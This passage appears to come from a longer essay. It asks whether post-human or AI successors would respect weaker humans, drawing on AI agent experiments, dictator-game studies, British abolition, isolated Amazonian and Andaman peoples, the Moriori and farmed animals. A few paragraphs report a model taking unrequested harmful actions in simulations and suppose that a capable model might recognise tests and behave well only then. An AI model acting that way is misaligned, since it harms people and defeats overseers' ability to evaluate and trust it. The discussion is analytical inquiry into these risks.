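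The comparison with Gandhi has limits. An agent could not edit the deeper dispositions it got from training, and a few lines in an instruction file are not what it fundamentally wants, in so far as it wants anything. The scores measured how well the programs worked, so two agents could get similar scores while holding quite different values. The narrowing gap is therefore not evidence of moral convergence. Liang and colleagues warn that a high score does not make a value statement ethically preferable or an agent safe.

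When Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement as a set of duties or as a list of outcomes to promote, average scores fell by more than 10,000 points, although the commitments were meant to be the same. The rewrites were also longer, which may partly explain the drop. Among weaker models from the same company, the difference between openness and conservation disappeared on the weakest but was larger on the middle one than on the strongest. A mind may therefore need some minimum ability before its stated values affect what it does, but these results do not suggest that the effect keeps growing with ability.

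In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, a more capable model took harmful actions that nobody had requested more often than an earlier model did. Greater ability might make models less restrained, but the developer had probably also trained the two models differently, and a weaker model may fail at harmful actions that it attempts. If both models attempted something harmful in 40% of runs, and the older one succeeded in a quarter of its attempts and the newer one in nine-tenths, an observer who counted only completed actions would record 10% for the older model and 36% for the newer, even though both attempted harm equally often. To isolate the effect of ability, researchers would need models that had the same training in values and differed only in what they could do, and would have to count attempts as well as successes.

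### From small changes to radical ones

Edwards and colleagues found that 15 extra IQ points went with 0.35 standard deviations less authoritarianism between siblings. Someone could try to apply this to a successor with an IQ of 1,000, if that meant anything. It would be 60 standard deviations above the human average, and so

60 × 0.35 = 21

standard deviations less authoritarian than the average person. The questionnaire could not even record such a result, because a person can do no more than strongly disagree with all 12 statements. The straight line describes people within a few dozen IQ points of one another, and nobody knows what shape it takes beyond them. It could level off, or turn around once a mind was so far ahead that it stopped regarding others as fellow reasoners.

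Evidence about small changes is better for testing general claims than for forecasting what successors would do. A single patient whose values changed because of an electrode disproves the claim that values change only when a person finds a reason to change them. The games with fewer expected rounds count against the claim that intelligence always makes people more cooperative. These results would stand even if successors were nothing like the students or patients studied. But they cannot establish that most successors would keep the principle, because that depends on how often each effect occurs in minds that nobody has studied.

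Enhancing people in small steps and watching how they treat other people's refusals could still be useful, because the effects of one small change are good evidence about the effects of the next. Doctors might give 200 volunteers an implant that raised IQ by 15 points and compare them with people still waiting for the operation. The results would be a reasonable guide to the effects of a second such implant but a worse guide to those of a tenth, and by then the volunteers might know which answers the examiners wanted.

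It is also hard to tell from language models how greater ability affects values. Researchers can compare dozens of models of widely varying ability, but companies train them to give acceptable answers, so a gentle reply may reflect that training rather than greater ability. A very capable model may also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Asking a model what it prefers would be less informative than testing whether it behaves well when that means giving something up and it has no sign that anyone is watching.

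Another difference is that a successor would gain ability and power together, whereas the studies of people looked only at ability. None of the participants became powerful by being intelligent. The cleverest student in the cooperation experiment still needed her partner's goodwill to earn 48 points, and the volunteer on citalopram could not have kept the stranger in the laboratory for another day. Both remained subject to the same laws as everyone else.

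## How the strong have treated those who could not resist

Economists use the dictator game to give one student complete control over another's money for a few minutes, though they cannot give anyone lasting power over another person. The student, called the dictator, decides how to divide a sum with an anonymous stranger, who has no say and cannot retaliate. Typically, more than 60% of dictators give something away, and the average gift is about a fifth of the sum. Many economists took this as evidence that people care about strangers even when they gain nothing by it. If they were right, unenhanced humans could hope for similar generosity from successors who began as people.

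### Dictators who may also take

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) varied what the dictator could do. Two players received $5 each, and one of them, the dictator, received another $5. In the standard version, dictators could only keep the extra money or give some of it to the other player, a stranger. In other versions, they could also take money from the stranger. Different University of Maryland students played each version.

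| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer to the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| The same, with money both players had earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

A student who gives $2 because she wants the stranger to have it can still give $2 when taking is allowed. Concern for how the money is finally divided therefore cannot explain why most of the giving stopped. List suggests that students judged what was decent by the options available. Keeping the extra $5 looks mean if the only alternative is to give some of it away, but quite restrained if the student could have taken all the stranger's money.

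Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, found the same reversal and concluded that the generosity might be an artefact of the experiment. Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, repeated the test over the internet with Danish adults aged 21 to 84, and the share who gave fell from 74% to 34%. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) redid an earlier survey of dictator experiments and also found that an option to take significantly reduced giving. The effect looks solid, which makes gifts a poor basis for judging a successor. A successor that was generous when it could only help people or ignore them might take a great deal once it was able to.

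Ownership protects people to some extent. In List's last version, both players first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, and 66% of dictators then neither gave nor took anything. But Cappelen and colleagues found no such protection when both players had earned the same amount for the same work. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments and found that people left strangers 35.5% of the money when the experimenter described the choice as taking from them, but 27.5% when the experimenter described it as giving to them. Successors might likewise be more reluctant to take the Earth if they thought it already belonged to the people on it than if they thought they were deciding how much of it to hand over.

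Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, asked whether dictators are kinder to people who trust them. Their 288 participants were students in the Czech city of Brno. In some games the weaker player chose whether to take part, and in others a random device decided. When dictators were allowed to take, the share who gave fell from 64% to 42% in the random games and from 50% to 43% in the games with volunteers, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically reliable. Dictators who could take removed an average of 8 units from volunteers and 6 from players entered at random, which is no real difference. Post-human successors might likewise be no kinder to people who put themselves in their power as a gesture of good faith.

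Even so, only about a third of the dictators who could take from involuntary partners took the maximum. The rest showed some restraint when nobody could punish them, though the stakes were a few euros and every dictator expected to be an ordinary student again afterwards.

### Britain and the slave trade

Britain gave up a great deal to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. Between 1791 and 1805 its ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and in 1805–06 its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to free the slaves in Britain's colonies. For sixty years the navy and the Foreign Office also tried to stop other countries from trading slaves. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that about 5,000 Britons died as a result of these efforts, which cost Britain 1.78% of national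 income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries spent an average of 0.23% of national income on aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996.

The naval, legal and diplomatic effort accounts for only 0.05 points of that 1.78%. The historian Alan Lester rightly objects to campaigners who present the whole sum as the cost of the patrols. The rest is mainly income that Britain could have had, such as 0.55 points from the slave trade and 0.54 from exports to the West Indies. Lost income matters most for predicting successors, though, because a successor that refrained from coercing people would mainly lose what it could have gained by coercing them. The total is rough. Kaufmann and Pape's separate items add up to 1.95%, and most depend on guesses about how trade would have grown if slavery had continued.

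By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery was immoral, but no significant group campaigned against it until the 1780s. A historian of abolition describes this gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*. Kaufmann and Pape think religion moved people to act. Protestants outside the established Church came to believe that God would punish England for slavery and its other corruption. Their three largest sects made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s, but the main parties were so evenly matched that these sects could bargain for what they wanted.

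Other writers give principle more of the credit. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, attributes the end of the trade to people who had come to see it as an unconscionable violation of human rights. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that ideology was the main influence on how members of Parliament voted when opponents tried to end the patrols. These accounts can be reconciled. Many members plainly had convictions, which became policy because a determined minority had something to trade. The slaves also applied pressure when tens of thousands of them rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted for emancipation.

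Cost still made a difference. For eleven years import duties protected sugar from the British colonies against slave-grown sugar, and British consumers paid over £5 million a year extra as a result. In 1846 Parliament decided to equalise the duties, which had been one of the more expensive parts of Britain's policy. Four years later it refused to withdraw the African squadron, one of the cheapest parts.

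The Royal Navy's campaign against the slave trade also fell well short of non-coercion. According to Marginal Revolution, the patrols freed about 150,000 people, but The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* says that few of them experienced true freedom. Blackburn's *Gunboat Abolitionism* adds that captives the navy handed to the Spanish or Brazilian authorities became a kind of state property, hardly better off than slaves. A post-human successor could be just as sincere about rescuing people from one form of coercion and still decide for them where to live and work.

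Slaveholders also did not let people go as soon as their labour became less profitable. Martins (2026) argues in *Capital and Coercion* that small and middling households kept slaves after the 1807 ban largely because slaves stored wealth and could serve as collateral for loans. This slightly weakens the hope that successors would have no motive to exploit people whose work was worthless to them.

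### Peoples whom governments leave alone

A few governments have decided not to disturb some of the weakest people alive, who have nothing to offer the states around them except land. Until 1987 Brazil's agency for Indigenous affairs, FUNAI, tried to make contact with isolated groups in the Amazon by leaving them machetes and cooking pots. Influenza and measles often killed half a group or more within a few years of contact. Sydney Possuelo and other field agents who had watched this happen persuaded the agency to stop. It now observes isolated groups from a distance, tries to keep outsiders off their land, and makes contact only in an emergency or when a group seeks it.

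This policy is fairly close to the principle of non-coercion, since the state neither forces people out of the forest nor keeps them in it. In 2014 several young men from an isolated group walked into a village in the state of Acre and asked for help, saying that outsiders had killed many of their relatives. Health workers treated them for influenza. A defender of morphological freedom could still object that people who have never seen a clinic cannot meaningfully refuse one. But leaving them alone helps protect them from diseases such as measles that could kill them, and they can still ask about a clinic later.

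FUNAI has confirmed 28 isolated groups and has reports of more than 80 others. The largest concentration lives in the Javari Valley, a reserve of about 85,000 square kilometres, or 1% of Brazil. Loggers, miners, poachers and ranchers regularly invade such land for profit. In June 2022 men involved in illegal fishing murdered Bruno Pereira, who had once run FUNAI's department for isolated peoples, and the journalist Dom Phillips in the Javari region. Two months later agents in Rondônia found the body of a man who had lived alone for some 26 years after settlers killed the rest of his people. FUNAI had kept about 8,000 hectares closed to everyone else to protect him. In October 2025 the campaign group Survival International counted 196 uncontacted groups worldwide, most in the Amazon, and warned that about half could disappear within ten years.

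In Brazil, government agents clearly protected isolated groups partly because they believed in doing so. In 2020 one such group killed Rieli Franciscato, an agent who had spent decades in this work, with an arrow to the chest. His colleagues did not retaliate. But most of the people who stood to profit from the land had never shared that belief, so upholding it depended on a small agency with too few guards. A successor that respected unenhanced humans would similarly have to restrain any other successors that did not.

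India gives up much less by leaving North Sentinel Island alone. The island, in the Bay of Bengal, covers about 60 square kilometres and has perhaps 50 to 200 inhabitants. No outsider speaks their language, but they make their refusal of contact clear, usually by shooting arrows at visitors. In 1880 a British officer kidnapped two adults and four children from the island, and both adults soon died of disease. Indian officials brought coconuts from 1967 onwards and sometimes got close enough to hand them over, but they ended these visits in the 1990s.

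Indian law now forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, although people occasionally do. The islanders killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018. India did not punish the islanders, and it left Chau's body on the island. In March 2025 the police arrested another American, who had landed briefly and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke on the beach.

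This is probably the most encouraging case for unenhanced humans. India, a nuclear-armed state of 1.4 billion people, accepts a refusal of contact from a group it could easily overpower, even after the group killed people. Its restraint is partly moral, because officials know what earlier contact did to other Andaman islanders. But the island is only about one part in 50,000 of India's land, so India gives up little by leaving it alone.

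The government has been less cautious on Great Nicobar, further south, where a few hundred Shompen live in the forest, most of them avoiding outsiders. In 2022 it approved a container port, an airport, a power station and a new town there, at a cost of about $9 billion. It says the project will not displace the Shompen. Critics, including a group of genocide scholars who wrote to the Indian president in 2024, think that disease and the loss of forest could destroy them. Both islands fall under the same protective law, and the main difference between them is the value of a harbour on Great Nicobar, which is close to one of the world's busiest shipping lanes.

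### The Moriori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, had a stricter principle than any in the transhumanist texts. A leader called Nunuku forbade killing several centuries ago. Men who quarrelled could fight with sticks but had to stop when either drew blood.

In November and December 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a ship whose crew they had forced to carry them. They had guns, and wars fought with guns had driven them from their homes. They walked across the islands claiming land. The Moriori, who numbered about 1,700, met to decide what to do. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, pointing out that the Moriori outnumbered the newcomers. The elders replied that Nunuku's law was a moral command that still applied when obeying it was dangerous, and the meeting agreed to keep it.

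The invaders killed perhaps 300 people and enslaved the rest. They forbade Moriori to marry one another. By 1862 only about 100 were left. Most of the others had died of disease, overwork and, according to the survivors, despair. A magistrate sent by the colonial government ended their slavery in 1863. In 1870 a colonial court nevertheless awarded more than 97% of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, on the ground that they had conquered it. The New Zealand government reached a settlement with Moriori descendants in 2020.

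Nothing restrained the stronger side in this case until outsiders arrived. The invaders could not have mistaken the Moriori for animals, since the two peoples shared Polynesian ancestors and could largely understand each other's speech. The invaders explained afterwards that they had followed custom, which allowed conquerors to take land and people. Recognising others as persons therefore does not protect them if one's morality permits treating persons this way. The Moriori are one of the best examples of people who kept a principle when keeping it was ruinous, since it gave them no protection against invaders who had grown up with a different one. Their principle had lasted for centuries, and they kept it despite a direct argument for abandoning it. This supports goal preservation, at least for a small society in which everyone had grown up with the same rule.

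### Farmed animals

People slaughter roughly 85 billion land animals a year, about 75 billion of them chickens. At any moment farms hold around 27 billion chickens, 1.5 billion cattle and nearly a billion pigs. Fish farms kill roughly 80 to 170 billion fish a year, a number researchers have to estimate from the fish's total weight. No other group in the power of a stronger one is nearly as large, and none is less able to resist.

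The people responsible generally want animals to be protected. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32% of Americans said that animals should have the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, and most of the others wanted some protection for them. Yet in a separate poll in 2018, only about 5% called themselves vegetarian. American law has a similar gap between principle and practice. A 1958 federal statute requires slaughterhouses to make livestock insensible to pain before killing them, but the government does not apply it to poultry, which account for more than nine in ten of the land animals slaughtered in the country.

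Benefiting from animals may also affect what people believe about them. In an experiment published in 2010, Steve Loughnan and colleagues gave volunteers either dried beef or nuts, supposedly as part of a study of consumer behaviour, and then asked about the moral standing of animals. Those who had eaten beef thought that fewer animals deserved moral concern and rated a cow's moral status lower. A post-human successor might gain far more by concluding that humans rank below it than these volunteers gained from a snack.

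The strong do show restraint when they lose little by it. The European Union passed a directive in 1999 that banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012, giving farmers time to replace them. Egg prices rose sharply when the ban took effect but later came down. Most countries agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, by which time substitutes had replaced whale oil in nearly all its uses. Voters, campaigners and shoppers brought about these changes, since hens and whales could not apply pressure themselves. Unenhanced humans who had lost all their power would also need some of the powerful to campaign for them.

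A defender of human status will say that animals are a poor comparison because they cannot give reasons or say no. This is the argument about moral status again, and it may be correct, but people were eating animals long before any philosopher asked what entitled them to. The history of farming therefore suggests that a strong party often decides first what it wants from a weaker one and later looks for a relevant difference between them.

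### Why posthumans might not follow the human pattern

The Great Nicobar project, the sugar duties and the poultry exemption might suggest that people show restraint only while it requires little sacrifice. This is a decent rule for humans, although Britain's sixty-year campaign against the slave trade and the Moriori's refusal to fight their invaders don't fit it well. It is a much weaker guide to how posthumans would behave.

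The people in these cases shared a psychology with their human victims. An English reader of the former slave Olaudah Equiano's 1789 autobiography already knew what fear, thirst and the loss of a sister were like, and so could be moved by his account. An enhanced person or an upload might still know these feelings. An artificial intelligence might understand them only as a zoologist understands echolocation, and then the abolitionists' appeals to sympathy would not work. But cruelty also draws on this shared psychology. Slaveholders enjoyed their rank and feared losing it, and Ngāti Mutunga wanted a secure home after years of war. A successor with no pride to defend and no memory of humiliation might never want to dominate anyone. The difference in psychology therefore makes human history a less reliable guide to how posthumans would behave, but does not show whether they would be better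 or worse.

Human rulers also usually needed their subjects' labour or feared revolt. In Jamaica, where enslaved people outnumbered whites by more than ten to one, planters needed them for the harvest and feared they would rebel. A post-human successor that needed no workers and feared no revolt would be closer to the strong party in Hume's example of creatures too weak to resist. It would have less reason to enslave people, but also less reason to keep them alive. The choice between trade and seizure might then depend only on land and energy, as it did for most outsiders in the Amazon.

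Another difference is that human rulers die or lose office. Much of the moral change in Britain happened because new people gained power, especially after the Reform Act of 1832 gave many middle-class men the vote. Few of the planters changed their views. A successor that lived indefinitely and preserved its goals might never hand over power to anyone with better views. If its views were good to begin with, the same permanence would protect people from the kind of retreat Parliament made over sugar in 1846.

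The historical record is also a poor sample. It makes the strong look kinder than they were, because peoples who were wiped out completely left few accounts of it. But it also underreports restraint, since historians had nothing to write about when a powerful tribe left its neighbours in peace for 500 years, and that makes the strong look worse. Nobody knows how far these two distortions cancel out.

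Finally, India's advantage over the Sentinelese comes from numbers, weapons and institutions, not better brains. A Sentinelese baby brought up in Chennai could become an Indian admiral. The same has been true in every case of one human group dominating another, so people who justified domination by claiming natural superiority were wrong about the facts, and their critics could show it. Unenhanced humans could not make the same reply to a successor whose claim to greater ability was true. The only large differences in natural ability on record are between humans and other animals.
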